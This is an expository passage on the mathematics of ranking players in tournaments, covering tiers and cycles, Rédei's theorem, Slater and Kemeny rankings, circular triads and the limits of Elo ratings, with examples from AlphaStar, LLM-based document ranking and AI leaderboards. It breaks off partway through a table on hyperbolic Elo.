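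Even with ties, the tiers can be listed so that no player beats anyone in an earlier tier, but Bang-Jensen and Gutin point out that there may be more than one such list. For example, if rock-paper-scissors gains a player who ties with everyone, that player can go above or below the other three.

Camion's theorem doesn't apply to the five-player game because tied players have no arrow between them. Bang-Jensen and Gutin state the theorem for diagrams that may have arrows in both directions between two players, so it would apply if each tie counted as an arrow both ways. The game would then have the full cycle a, b, d, e, c. But b only ties with d, and e only ties with c, so this isn't a cycle of wins.

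With ties allowed, finding the longest cycle is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast method for it, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of players. Such a method would lead to a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Games with ties can imitate any diagram of dots and arrows, and deciding whether an arbitrary diagram has a cycle through all its dots is a classic NP-hard problem. Such a diagram may have arrows both ways between two dots, whereas two players can't each beat the other. *The Complexity of Hamiltonian Cycles and Paths with Prescribed Walk Lengths* (Kumar, Mari and Sandeep, 2026) handles these two-way arrows with a short construction.

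Each dot v becomes three players, v₁, v₂ and v₃, where v₁ beats v₂ and v₂ beats v₃. For each arrow from u to v in the diagram, u₃ beats v₁. All other pairs tie. Since v₂ loses only to v₁ and beats only v₃, any cycle through all the players must go from v₁ to v₂ to v₃. Shrinking each trio back to a dot turns this cycle into one through all the dots, and expanding the dots turns a cycle through the diagram into one through all the players. The game is therefore cyclic exactly when the diagram has a cycle through all its dots.

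With ties, telling a cyclic game from a hybrid one is hard because it requires deciding whether a full cycle exists. Checking whether a game is transitive is still easy, since it only requires looking at every set of three players.

Finding the longest cycle is manageable for small games but gets harder as players are added, because each additional player doubles the number of subsets of players to check. With 20 players, a computer can go through all of the roughly one million subsets and record where a chain of wins through each one can start and end.

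## When does a ranking agree with every result?

Among regular games, only transitive ones have a ranking that agrees with every result, and each has exactly one. In *Tournaments*, Armstrong (2006) calls this a perfect ranking, and calls any result that contradicts a ranking an upset.

If a ranking agrees with every result, the game must be transitive. Suppose i beats j and j beats k. Then the ranking places i above j and j above k, so it places i above k. Since i and k don't tie, one of them beats the other, and it must be i because a win for k would contradict the ranking.

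Conversely, every transitive game has such a ranking. The winner of each pair has more total wins than the loser, so ordering the players by total wins puts every winner above the loser.

A tournament can have at most one perfect ranking. Any two different rankings put at least one pair of players in opposite orders. Those two players don't tie, so their result contradicts one of the rankings. In version 2, for example, ABCDEF is the only one of the 720 possible orders that agrees with every result.

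Ties change both halves of the theorem. If A beats C and B ties with both, the orders ABC, BAC and ACB all agree with every result. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, the order ABC agrees with every result even though the game isn't transitive. When players can tie, a ranking that agrees with every win exists exactly when the game has no cycle.

Armstrong points out that perfect rankings almost never exist in large random tournaments. If coin tosses decide every result among ten players, the chance of a perfect ranking is about one in ten million. Real players differ in strength, so we can't infer from this how often perfect rankings occur in practice.

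### Ranking by tiers

If a game isn't transitive, a ranking can still avoid contradictions by letting some players share a place. A result contradicts such a ranking only if the loser ranks above the winner.

In a regular game, every player in a higher tier beats every player in a lower one, so no result contradicts a ranking that gives each tier one place, from top to bottom.

No ranking can be more detailed than this without contradicting a result. If i and j belong to the same tier, one chain of wins leads from i to j and another leads from j back to i. In a ranking that contradicts no result, nobody is placed below a player they beat, so i is at least as high as j by the first chain, and j is at least as high as i by the second. They must therefore share a place. The only other rankings without contradictions are those that merge neighbouring tiers, which are less detailed.

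In version 1, A ranks first, followed by B, C and D tied, then E, then F. This ranking orders 12 of the 15 pairs. Any order of B, C and D contradicts at least one result. The orders BCD, CDB and DBC each contradict one, and the other three each contradict two.

B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. No order of the three fits all these results, so they share a place, but they aren't necessarily equally strong. For example, B might beat C in 90% of their matches.

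A cyclic game has only one tier, so the only ranking that no result contradicts puts everyone in the same place. If F beat A in version 2, that single result would put all six players in the same place. Avoiding every contradiction can therefore remove all distinctions between players, which is the main reason to consider rankings that accept a few contradictions.

A ranking captures much more of the order among the 20 AlphaStar players that Vadori and Savani studied. Ranking the players by their nine tiers orders 124 of the 190 pairs, and the other 66 are all among the twelve players in the eighth tier. The ranking therefore gives the order of the seven best players, but it doesn't determine which player is tenth best.

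Vadori and Savani also recovered the nine tiers with a neural network that learned a rating for each player. They penalised the network only when a rating difference contradicted a result or separated two players who tied. They didn't require the twelve players to have equal ratings, but the twelve form a cycle, so if each player's rating is at least as high as the next player's, all the way round, the ratings must all be equal.

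### Rédei's theorem

The mathematician László Rédei proved in 1934 that the players of any regular game can form a line in which each beats the next. Armstrong's proof adds players one at a time. Each newcomer goes directly in front of the first player in the line whom they beat, or at the end if they beat nobody. The newcomer beats nobody further forward, so the player directly in front, if there is one, beats the newcomer.

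A line-up like this looks like a ranking, but it only has to match the results between neighbours. Each of version 1's three line-ups contradicts one result between players who aren't neighbours:

| Line-up | Contradicted result |
|---|---|
| ABCDEF | D beats B |
| ACDBEF | B beats C |
| ADBCEF | C beats D |

A line-up can fit the results much worse than this. If each of 20 players beats the next in line but loses to everyone further along, the line-up matches 19 results and contradicts the other 171.

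In a cyclic game, a line-up doesn't show who is best, because a full cycle can be cut just before any player to put that player first, or just after to put that player last. Version 3 has 27 line-ups, and each of the six players comes first in at least one.

In a hybrid game without ties, every line-up keeps the tiers in order, but any member of a tier can come first within it. So the tier ranking places i above j exactly when i stands ahead of j in every line-up.

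Rédei's full theorem is that the number of line-ups is always odd. *An introduction to graph theory* calls this the hard Rédei theorem. It implies the easy one, that at least one line-up exists, because zero is even. Schweser, Stiebitz and Toft (2025) explain in *The Tournament Theorem of Rédei revisited* that reversing one result never changes whether the number of line-ups is odd or even. Any regular game can be made transitive by a series of such reversals, and a transitive game has exactly one line-up, so the original number must be odd. For example, reversing one result in version 2 gives version 1, and reversing another gives version 3. Versions 1, 2 and 3 have 1, 3 and 27 line-ups respectively.

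### Layered games

Czarnecki and colleagues use the same idea to describe games such as Go and StarCraft, treating strategies as the players. In a k-layered game, the strategies divide into k layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Czarnecki and colleagues also restrict the sizes of the layers, which may grow from the top down to some point and may only shrink after it. This reflects their hypothesis that games people enjoy have few very strong strategies, few very weak ones and many in between.

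In a regular game, each layer consists of one tier or several neighbouring tiers. Version 1 is a 4-layered game, with layers of 1, 3, 1 and 1, and the AlphaStar example has nine layers. But the condition on size sometimes forces tiers to merge. If a game has tiers of 3, 1 and 3 players, the middle tier must join one of the others, which leaves at most two layers. Ties can also force tiers to merge, because a strategy in a higher layer must beat those below, not just tie with them.

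Every finite game is trivially layered because all its strategies can form a single layer, though Czarnecki and colleagues note that this isn't useful. At the other extreme, a regular transitive game has as many layers as strategies.

The size of the layers matters for training game-playing programs. One training method keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats them all. In a transitive game, keeping one strategy is enough, because each replacement is better than the last. In a layer like rock-paper-scissors, a method that keeps only one can cycle forever. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that in a layered game the method reaches the best strategies if it keeps at least as many strategies as the largest layer contains.

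"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also notes that real games don't divide neatly into layers. It shows that Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, all of which must share one layer.

### Shared ranks in document search

*BLITZRANK* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) uses tiers to rank documents by relevance to a search query. A keyword search finds 100 documents, then a language model compares 10 or 20 of them at a time. The algorithm records a winner for every pair in each group, and compares the tiers of other pairs using chains of wins. If document a beats b and b beats c, then a's tier is at least as high as c's, even if the model never compared a with c.

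The algorithm ranks each document by how many others have a chain of wins to it, so documents in the same tier share a rank. It stops once each of the current top ten has a chain to or from every one of the other 99 documents. If tenth place falls inside a tier, any members of that tier can fill the remaining places. In version 1, for example, A and any two of B, C and D make a valid top three.

Agrawal and colleagues tested BlitzRank on 14 datasets with five language models. It generally matched or exceeded the quality of comparable methods while using 25–40% fewer tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. They also compared it with a pairwise method, which shows the model two documents at a time. Averaged over two of the models, BlitzRank with groups of 10 scored 56.9 out of 100 on a standard measure of ranking quality, and the pairwise method scored 57.0. BlitzRank used about 42,000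 tokens per query, compared with 324,000 for the pairwise method.

Most documents ended up with a rank of their own. On one dataset of 43 queries, the 100 documents for each query formed an average of 93.7 tiers when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged them in groups of 10, and 85.3 when it judged them in groups of 20. These numbers may overstate how consistent the model was, because BlitzRank stops before comparing every pair, and further comparisons could merge tiers but not split them.

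Documents in the same tier also tended to have similar keyword-search scores. In groups of 10, the standard deviation of these scores was 0.605, compared with 1.032 for equally large groups of neighbouring documents that weren't tied. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that cycles mostly involve documents that are hard to separate. The evidence is indirect, because a keyword score measures shared words more than relevance. They acknowledge that one mistaken judgment could in principle merge a long chain of documents into a single tier.

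### Ranking only some of the players

Leaving some players out can also produce a perfect ranking. In version 1, removing any one of B, C or D leaves five players in a perfect order. Version 3 requires removing at least two players, because the circular triads AEF and BCD share no players. Removing D and F is enough.

Every regular game with n players contains at least 1 + ⌊log₂ n⌋ players who form a transitive game (⌊log₂ n⌋ is the whole part of log₂ n). Erdős and Moser, in *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*, credit this result to Stearns. The average win total is (n−1)/2, so some player beats at least half of the others. We put that player at the top, discard everyone who beat them, and repeat with the remaining players. Each new choice lost to all the earlier ones, so the chosen players form a perfect ranking.

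With 20 players, at least 10 remain after the first choice, then at least 5, 2 and 1, so the ranking has at least five players. Molnár-Sáska (2026), in *Tournaments*, gives a variant that can start with any player. Either the players they beat or the players they lost to make up at least half of the others. The variant keeps the larger group and ranks the chosen player above those they beat or below those they lost to.

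Some games allow little more than this. In an example from Erdős and Moser, seven players sit around a table and each beats the players one, two and four seats further round. The first player in a ranking must beat everyone else in it, but each player beats only three others. Those three form a circular triad, so at most two of them can join the ranking. A ranking that agrees with every result can therefore include at most three of the seven players.

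Erdős and Moser use a counting argument for larger games. A group of k players has k(k−1)/2 results. If coin tosses decide them, they all fit a given order with probability 1 in 2^(k(k−1)/2). In a game with n players, there are fewer than n^k ways to choose k players and put them in order. If n^k is no larger than 2^(k(k−1)/2), the average number of perfectly ordered groups is below one, so some game has none. For example, some games with 1,000 players have no group of 21 that can be ranked perfectly, while Stearns's argument guarantees that every game of this size has such a group of 10.

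Neiman, Mackey and Heule (2020), in *Tighter Bounds on Directed Ramsey Number R(7)*, list the smallest numbers of players that guarantee a perfect ranking of a given size:

| Players ranked | Players needed | Players needed by Stearns's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 14 | 16 |
| 6 | 28 | 32 |
| 7 | 34 to 47 | 64 |

Neiman and colleagues narrowed the range in the last row with computer searches. Erdős and Moser could not rule out that Stearns's formula was exact, or decide whether 15 players might allow a ranking of only four. The table shows that even 14 players always allow a ranking of five, so the formula is not exact and 15 players always allow five as well.

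These guarantees are for the worst case. In a game with several tiers, a perfect ranking can usually include more players, because it can combine players from every tier. If no two of the AlphaStar players tie, at least 12 of the 20 can be ranked perfectly: the eight who are each alone in a tier and at least four from the tier of twelve.

The order can depend on who is left out. In version 1, B ranks above C if D is left out, C ranks above D if B is left out, and D ranks above B if C is left out. Someone who wanted B to rank above C could therefore leave out D and get that result without contradicting any match.

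## How far is a game from having a ranking?

Suppose 20 players are ranked so that each beats everyone below them, except that the last beats the first. The game is cyclic because that one upset turns the chain of wins from first to last into a cycle of all 20 players. But the ranking still agrees with 189 of the 190 results.

Suppose that a champion beats 19 other players, who sit around a table and each beat the next nine clockwise. The champion never loses and so belongs to no cycle, which makes the game hybrid, with a maximal cycle of 19. The champion's place at the top is almost the only order in this game, because each of the other players has nine wins and nine losses against the rest of the table, and the results look the same from every seat.

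The hybrid game is therefore much further from having a ranking than the cyclic one. A game's kind is a poor measure of this distance because it depends on whether some cycle includes everybody, which a single result can decide. The length of the maximal cycle is no better, since it is 20 in one game and 19 in the other.

Vadori and Savani remark in a footnote that one cannot assign meaningful, distinct skill levels to the players of a cyclic game. This is true if the levels must never put a loser above a winner, because all players in a cycle must then share one level. But it is misleading about skill. In the one-upset game, if the favourite in every pair wins 70% of matches, the second player wins 68% of matches against the whole field and the second-to-last wins 32%. The remark is much more accurate for the 19 players at the table, but they are part of a hybrid game.

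### Counting circular triads

Kendall and Babington Smith measured inconsistency by counting circular triads. The one-upset game has 18, because each of the 18 players in the middle forms one with the first and last players. The champion's game has 285, all of them among the players around the table.

The win totals determine the number of circular triads, d. With s for a player's number of wins, d is the total number of triples minus those that aren't circular:

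d = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ s(s−1)/2

The win totals always average (n−1)/2, so the formula can be rewritten in terms of how far each total is from that average:

d = (n³ − n)/24 − ½ Σ (s − (n−1)/2)²

The more equal the win totals, the more circular triads there are. If n is odd, everyone can win exactly half of their matches, so the last term can be zero and the maximum is (n³ − n)/24. If n is even, every total is at least half a win away from the average, so the last term is at least n/8 and the maximum is (n³ − 4n)/24.

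Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence, ζ, compares the number of triads with this maximum:

- for odd n, ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³ − n)
- for even n, ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³ − 4n)

A coefficient of 1 means the game is transitive, and 0 means it has as many circular triads as possible. With 20 players the maximum is 330 circular triads, so the coefficient is 1 − 18/330 = 0.945 for the one-upset game and 1 − 285/330 = 0.136 for the champion's game. With six players the maximum is 8. Versions 1, 2 and 3 of the six-player example have 1, 0 and 5 circular triads, so their coefficients are 0.875, 1 and 0.375.

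The champion's game has 285 circular triads. That is also the average for 20 players if coin tosses decided every result, because each of the 1,140 triples would then be circular with probability 1/4. But coin tosses would produce a player who beats everyone only about once in 26,000 round robins. A game can therefore have a low coefficient even when it has a very clear winner.

The original coefficient requires every comparison to have a winner. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method* (2017) extends it to comparisons that can end in a tie.

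### Counting the results to reverse

Slater's index is the smallest number of results that must be reversed to make a regular game transitive. It is also the smallest number of results that a ranking can contradict. A ranking that achieves this minimum is a Slater ranking.

The index is 0 for version 2 of the six-player example, which is already transitive, and 1 for version 1, where reversing D's win over B is enough. It is 2 for version 3. The circular triads BCD and AEF share no players, so no single reversal can break both, but reversing D's win over B and F's win over A produces version 2.

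Version 3 has three Slater rankings (ABCDEF, ACDBEF and ADBCEF). A comes first in all of them, although F beats A. The index is therefore more informative than the game's kind, which gives no reason to put A above anyone.

The one-upset game has an index of 1. In the champion's game, the first player in any order of the 19 at the table loses to nine players further down. The second also has nine losses, at most one of them to the player above, so at least eight contradict the order. The third has at least seven such losses, and so on. Every order therefore contradicts at least 9 + 8 + ... + 1 = 45 results. Listing the players clockwise from any seat contradicts exactly 45, so any of the 19 can come directly below the champion in a Slater ranking.

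So 145 of the 190 results fit a single ranking even in this game, which sounds better than a coefficient of 0.136. But every game has a ranking that agrees with at least half of the results, because if an order contradicts more than half, the reverse order contradicts fewer than half. Erdős and Moon (1965), in *On Sets of Consistent Arcs in a Tournament*, proved that some ranking always agrees with at least ⌊n/2⌋ × ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ results. Some player beats at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others, so we can put that player on top and repeat with the rest. For 20 players this guarantees 100 results out of 190. They also showed that in some large games even the best ranking agrees with barely more than half of the results, so the guarantee can't be much higher than half for large games.

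### Giving weight to the margins

Slater's index counts every contradicted result equally. John Kemeny's rule gives each result a weight and selects the ranking with the smallest total weight of contradicted results. In an election, the weight is the margin of victory. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (Lampis, 2021) describes Slater's rule as the special case in which all weights are equal.

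In Condorcet's second example, where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, three orders each contradict only one majority, so Slater's rule can't choose between them. Kemeny's rule contradicts the smallest majority, X's lead of six votes over Y, and gives the order Y, Z, X. This order also has the fewest disagreements with the voters' own rankings, counted pair by pair. Y wins, as it does under the rule Barnett attributes to Condorcet.

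The two rules can also disagree outright. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, give an example with four players, where each weight is the size of the log-odds:

| Result | Weight |
|---|---|
| C beats A | 25 |
| A beats B | 15 |
| A beats D | 8 |
| D beats C | 6 |
| B beats C | 5 |
| B beats D | 2 |

The only Slater ranking is ABDC. It contradicts just one result, but that result has the largest weight, 25. The order CABD contradicts two results with a total weight of 11, so it is the better ranking by Kemeny's rule. (Log-odds this large are unrealistic, but dividing all the weights by ten wouldn't change either ranking.)

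When the weights are log-odds, the order that Kemeny's rule picks by minimising the contradicted weight is also the maximum-likelihood order. An order's likelihood here is the product of the probabilities that each player beats each player ranked below them.

How often the rules disagree depends on the games. Liu and colleagues generated random games of the special type their method handles. The Slater ranking did not minimise the contradicted weight in 14.7% of four-player games and 63.6% of 32-player games.

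### Why the best ranking is hard to find

In a regular game, the longest cycle and the number of circular triads are quick to find, but Slater's index is NP-hard to compute. According to *On the Boolean dimension of a graph and other related parameters* (2021), Slater introduced the index in 1961, and Bang-Jensen and Thomassen asked in 1992 how hard it was to compute. Alon in 2006 and Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo in 2007 independently proved it NP-hard. Conitzer had given another proof, without randomisation, in *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* (2005). Kemeny's problem is also NP-hard.

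Lampis, adapting a proof by Conitzer, shows why the best ranking is hard to find by turning a logical formula into a tournament. Each variable has its own set of large groups of players, and the order of these groups in a ranking makes the variable true or false. Each clause has a smaller group, which causes fewer contradictions if it can be placed among the groups of a variable whose value satisfies the clause. The best ranking therefore solves a logical problem for which nobody knows a fast method.

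Lampis also showed that it is even harder to decide whether a given player comes first in some Slater ranking. Checking a proposed ranking with that player on top means showing that no other ranking contradicts fewer results. The problem is as hard as any that a computer could solve quickly if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get all the answers at once. This is true even for tournaments that come from the votes of seven people.

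A computer can still find the best order for small games. Twenty players have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, but the computer can go through the subsets of players instead, as in the search for the longest cycle when there are ties. Finding the best order for every subset, from smallest to largest, takes roughly 20 million steps in total.

Conitzer found a shortcut for groups of players who all have the same results against everyone outside the group. At least one Slater ranking places the members of such a group next to each other, so we can rank them among themselves and then treat the group as a single player with a larger weight. In experiments, this made searches significantly faster, sometimes drastically.

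In a regular game each tier is a group of this sort, so the game's index is the sum of its tiers' indices. If none of the 20 AlphaStar players tie, only the tier of twelve can add to the index. The tiers alone then place the index between 1 and 30. It is at least 1 because the twelve form a cycle, and at most 30 because Erdős and Moon proved that some ranking of twelve players agrees with at least 36 of their 66 results.

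Approximating the minimum is easier than finding it exactly. *Kernels for Feedback Arc Set In Tournaments* (2009) credits Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy with a scheme for Slater's problem that finds a ranking within any chosen percentage, such as 1%, of the minimum number of contradictions. For a given percentage, its running time grows as a fixed power of n. The scheme also works with weights if they stay within a fixed range. With unrestricted weights, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum unless every NP problem has a fast solution.

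*Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) lists several simpler methods for approximating Kemeny's rule, which combines voters' rankings into one that minimises total disagreement with them. These methods guarantee a total disagreement of at most 2, 8/5 or 11/7 times the minimum, and the 11/7 method uses random choices.

### Games that sorting can solve

Liu and colleagues found a class of games, including many with cycles, for which Kemeny's problem is easy. Each player i has two numbers, x_i and y_i, and the log-odds that i beats j are x_i y_j − y_i x_j. If every y is 1, the log-odds are x_i − x_j, as in Elo ratings. Other values can produce cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors when three players' vectors (x_i, y_i) have equal length and point in evenly spaced directions.

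The method has three steps:

1. Draw an arrow from the origin to the point (x, y) for each player.
2. Add a closing arrow, which is minus the sum of all the others.
3. Start at the closing arrow, turn counterclockwise, and list the players in the order in which their arrows appear.

In the four-player example, the arrows are A = (4, −3), B = (1, 3), C = (−3, −4) and D = (0, 2). They add up to (2, −2), so the closing arrow is (−2, 2). Counterclockwise from the closing arrow, the players appear in the order C, A, B, D, which is the Kemeny ranking.

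This works because the closing arrow and the players' arrows form a closed loop when laid end to end, whatever the order of the players. The weight of the results that agree with the order, minus the weight of those that contradict it, equals twice the area of the loop, counting clockwise parts as negative. The area is largest when the arrows are sorted by direction, because the loop then has no dents or crossings.

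Once the arrows are known, the method only has to sort them. With 18 players it took 52 millionths of a second, compared with 0.44 seconds for the search through subsets.

Real win rates rarely have exactly this form, so Liu and colleagues also worked out how much error the ranking can tolerate. In the four-player example, the second-best order swaps B and D, whose result has a weight of 2. CABD is sure to remain the best order if the errors in the log-odds across all pairs add up to less than 2.

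They tested the method on 3,600 small games, each with seven language models, five questions and another language model as judge. Approximating each game with two numbers per model captured 89% of the squared variation in log-odds. In the 1,249 games with a circular triad, the resulting order fell short of the best order by 44% less, on average, than a ranking by each model's total log-odds. In the other games, ranking the models by number of wins did better, as expected, because it already gives a perfect ranking when there are no cycles or ties. The method also needs a result for every pair of models.

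### What each measure leaves out

| Game | Kind | Maximal cycle | Circular triads | Coefficient | Slater's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | hybrid | 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 of 15 |
| Version 2 | transitive | none | 0 | 1 | 0 of 15 |
| Version 3 | cyclic | 6 | 5 | 0.375 | 2 of 15 |
| One upset, 20 players | cyclic | 20 | 18 | 0.945 | 1 of 190 |
| Champion and table of 19 | hybrid | 19 | 285 | 0.136 | 45 of 190 |

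The coefficient depends only on the win totals, so games with the same totals have the same coefficient. For example, suppose seven players sit around a table and each beats the next three. There are 14 circular triads, the most possible, so the coefficient is 0, and Slater's index is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. In Erdős and Moser's game, each player beats those one, two and four seats further round. The coefficient is again 0, but the index is 7. An order with only six contradictions would need its first four players to form a transitive game, but no four players in this game do.

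Strang and colleagues object that counting triads favours short loops over long ones and gives results unequal weight. For example, if a player in an otherwise perfect order beats someone k places higher, that upset creates k − 1 circular triads. In the 20-player game, the last player beating the first would create 18 triads, while the twelfth beating the tenth would create one.

That isn't necessarily a fault. The worst player beating the best is a more surprising exception to a ranking than a defeat between near equals, but Slater's index is 1 in both cases. Strang and colleagues still prefer Slater's index in concept, because it measures the distance to the nearest transitive game.

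Neither measure takes win rates into account. If B, C and D in version 1 beat one another in a cycle 51% of the time, the coefficient and the index are the same as if they did so 99% of the time. Kemeny's rule distinguishes the two cases when payoffs are used as weights, because the smallest total weight a ranking can contradict is 0.02 in the first and 0.98 in the second. But the total doesn't show whether a ranking contradicts one large margin or many small ones. Strang and colleagues prefer to measure the size of a game's cyclic part, which also uses the win rates and is quick to compute.

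### The coefficient when players differ in strength

If each arrow records a single match, luck creates circular triads even when the underlying game is transitive. Kendall and Babington Smith, and later Moran, worked out how the number of triads varies when coin tosses decide every match. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) extends the theory to players of different strengths. In its model, each player has a randomly drawn type, and two players' types determine the probability that one beats the other.

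The model's own coefficient is 1 minus four times the probability that three randomly chosen players form a circular triad in single matches. The coefficient of a round robin approaches this value as the number of players grows. If there is a true order and the better player wins each match with probability p, the value is 1 − 4p(1−p). For p = 0.7 this is only 0.16, although the underlying game is perfectly transitive. The average coefficient of a 20-player round robin is higher, about 0.27, but still far below 1.

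The model's coefficient is 0 exactly when every type wins half of its matches on average. This is true both of coin tosses and of a population divided into equal groups of rock, paper and scissors players. A coefficient near 0 is therefore consistent with both pure luck and a strict cyclic pattern.

Chatterjee and Bhattacharya proved that the size of the random variation depends on how the circular triads are spread among the players:

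| Case | Typical variation in the number of triads | Effect on the coefficient's error of four times as many players |
|---|---|---|
| Some types belong to more circular triads than others | n^(5/2) | divides it by 2 |
| All types belong to equally many, but matches aren't all even | n² | divides it by 4 |
| Every match is a coin toss | n^(3/2) | divides it by 8 |

The variation follows a bell curve in the first and third cases, but in the second it does so only in the true-order example.

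The error shrinks fastest for coin tosses, so a margin of error that assumes coin tosses would be much too narrow for a large group of unequal players. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya give a procedure that tests which case applies, then calculates a suitable confidence interval. They tried it on four simulated populations, with 100 round robins of 1,000 players for each. The 95% intervals contained the true coefficient in 93 to 98 of the 100 round robins for each population.

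## Does a transitive game always have faithful ratings?

Every regular transitive game has one ranking that agrees with all its results. People who compute ratings usually also want the gap between two ratings to predict how often one player beats the other. Many transitive games have no such ratings. Even with unlimited data from a transitive game, Elo, the best-known method, can rate a player above someone who beats them.

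### The Elo model

The Elo model gives each player i a rating r_i and sets the probability that i wins a match against j to

p_ij = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

In other words, the log-odds of a win are the difference between the two players' ratings. Chess federations multiply the ratings by about 174, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper, although *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) traces it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Elo itself is a procedure for updating ratings after each match. If the players' strengths don't change and the updates gradually shrink, the ratings approach those that best fit all the matches at once.

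The model assumes that log-odds add along a chain, so the odds multiply. If A wins 70% of matches against B (odds of 7 to 3) and B wins 60% against C (3 to 2), then A's odds against C must be 7 to 2, a win rate of about 78%. This is a strong requirement because, with 20 players, 19 rating differences have to reproduce 190 win rates.

Strang and colleagues prove that ratings can reproduce every win rate if and only if the log-odds of winning sum to zero around every loop of players. If every pair has a win rate, it is enough to check the loops of three players. When the condition holds, one player can be rated 0, and every other player's rating is then their log-odds of beating that player.

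### From weak to additive transitivity

Every additive game is transitive, but several conditions lie between additivity and transitivity. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) defines a linear form. The first three apply when i wins at least half of its matches against j, and j wins at least half of its matches against k.

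| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak | p_ik is at least 0.5 |
| Moderate | p_ik is at least the smaller of p_ij and p_jk |
| Strong | p_ik is at least the larger of p_ij and p_jk |
| Linear | p_ij = F(r_i − r_j) for every pair, with some ratings and some increasing curve F |
| Additive in log-odds | the same, with the Elo curve σ as F |

Each condition implies all those above it. In a regular game, the weak condition is the same as transitivity. In the earlier game, A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 51% of the time. That game meets only the weak condition.

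In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) restate the strong condition as a requirement that the players can be ordered so that the higher of any two does at least as well as the lower against every opponent. They also give an example that is strong but not linear, in which buyers compare four cars. The cars are numbered from most to least comfortable and travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, respectively. Buyers always choose a car that travels at least 10 kilometres per litre further than the other. Otherwise, they tend to choose the more comfortable one. Car 1 wins 6/8 of the time against car 2 and 7/8 against car 3, while car 3 wins 5/8 against car 4, and car 2 always beats car 4.

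No combination of ratings and curve fits these numbers. Car 1 does better against car 2 than car 3 does against car 4, so we would need r_1 − r_2 > r_3 − r_4. This rearranges to r_1 − r_3 > r_2 − r_4, so car 1 would have to do at least as well against car 3 as car 2 does against car 4. But car 1's result against car 3 is 7/8, which is less than car 2's result of 1 against car 4.

A better curve can therefore improve the fit, but it can't always make it exact. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the Elo curve with one estimated from the data, but no choice of curve can fit the four cars. Such misfits needn't be small. Shah and colleagues prove that, for any number of players from four up, some strongly transitive games differ from every linear game by at least a fixed average squared error.

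### Elo ranks players by average win rate

When a game isn't additive, Elo still produces ratings, namely those that make the results as likely as possible. For one pair, the log-likelihood per match is p_ij ln σ(r_i − r_j) + p_ji ln σ(r_j − r_i). Its slope as r_i increases is p_ij − σ(r_i − r_j), the actual win rate minus the predicted one. If every pair plays equally often, the slopes for each player must sum to zero at the best fit, so

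Σ_j p_ij = Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) for every player i.

Each player's predicted total of wins equals the actual total, even if the predictions for individual opponents are wrong.

Let S(x) be the sum of σ(x − r_j) over all players j, including i itself, which adds one half to both sides of player i's equation. Player i's total is then S(r_i). Since S(x) increases with x, a player with a higher total has a higher rating. In a complete round robin with equal weights, the Elo ranking is therefore the ranking by average win rate. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove this in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, and Vadori and Savani use the same equations.

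In a strongly transitive game, this ranking is correct, because a higher player does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that the order by average score agrees with the true order in such games. A three-player example shows that the moderate condition isn't enough.

### Three players in the wrong order

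In a game from Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 wins against each of the others with probability g, and player 2 wins against player 3 with probability d. Both probabilities are above 0.5, so the game is transitive, with the order 1, 2, 3. It also meets the moderate condition, whatever the values of g and d. If each pair meets once, the expected numbers of wins are:

- player 1: 2g
- player 2: (1 − g) + d
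- player 3: (1 − g) + (1 − d)

Elo puts player 2 above player 1 when 1 − g + d > 2g, or d > 3g − 1. For g = 0.55 the threshold is 0.65, so d = 0.95 is well above it. Overall, player 1 then wins 55% of their matches and player 2 wins 70%. On the chess scale, with player 3 rated 0, player 1 is rated about 155 and player 2 about 231. These ratings predict that player 1 will win 39% of matches against player 2, but the true figure is 55%.

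The order is wrong for a sixth of the possible combinations of g and d. It is never wrong if g is at least 2/3.

Whether this matters depends on what the ranking is for. Player 2 is a better choice than player 1 against a random opponent from the list, which matches the Elo ranking, but player 1 is the one to pick against player 2.

The average also depends on which players are on the list. If it contains m copies of player 3, Elo puts player 2 above player 1 when d > g + (2g − 1)/m. With g = 0.6 and d = 0.75, Elo orders the two correctly with one copy but not with two. As m grows, the threshold falls towards g, the value of d above which strong transitivity fails.

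Copies can affect rankings even when the Elo model is exactly right. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study Arena, a website that ranks AI models by fitting the Elo model to users' votes. They prove that a company can gain by submitting the same AI model several times, because each copy collects its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky rating. Unlike the reversal in the three-player game, this advantage disappears with enough votes.

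### Hyperbolic Elo

Vadori and Savani give an example with four players, in the true order 1, 2, 3, 4, and a method that corrects Elo's order. The payoffs are:

| Pair | True payoff | Elo | Hyperbolic Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.148 |
| 1 against 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.155 |
| 1 against 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1 |
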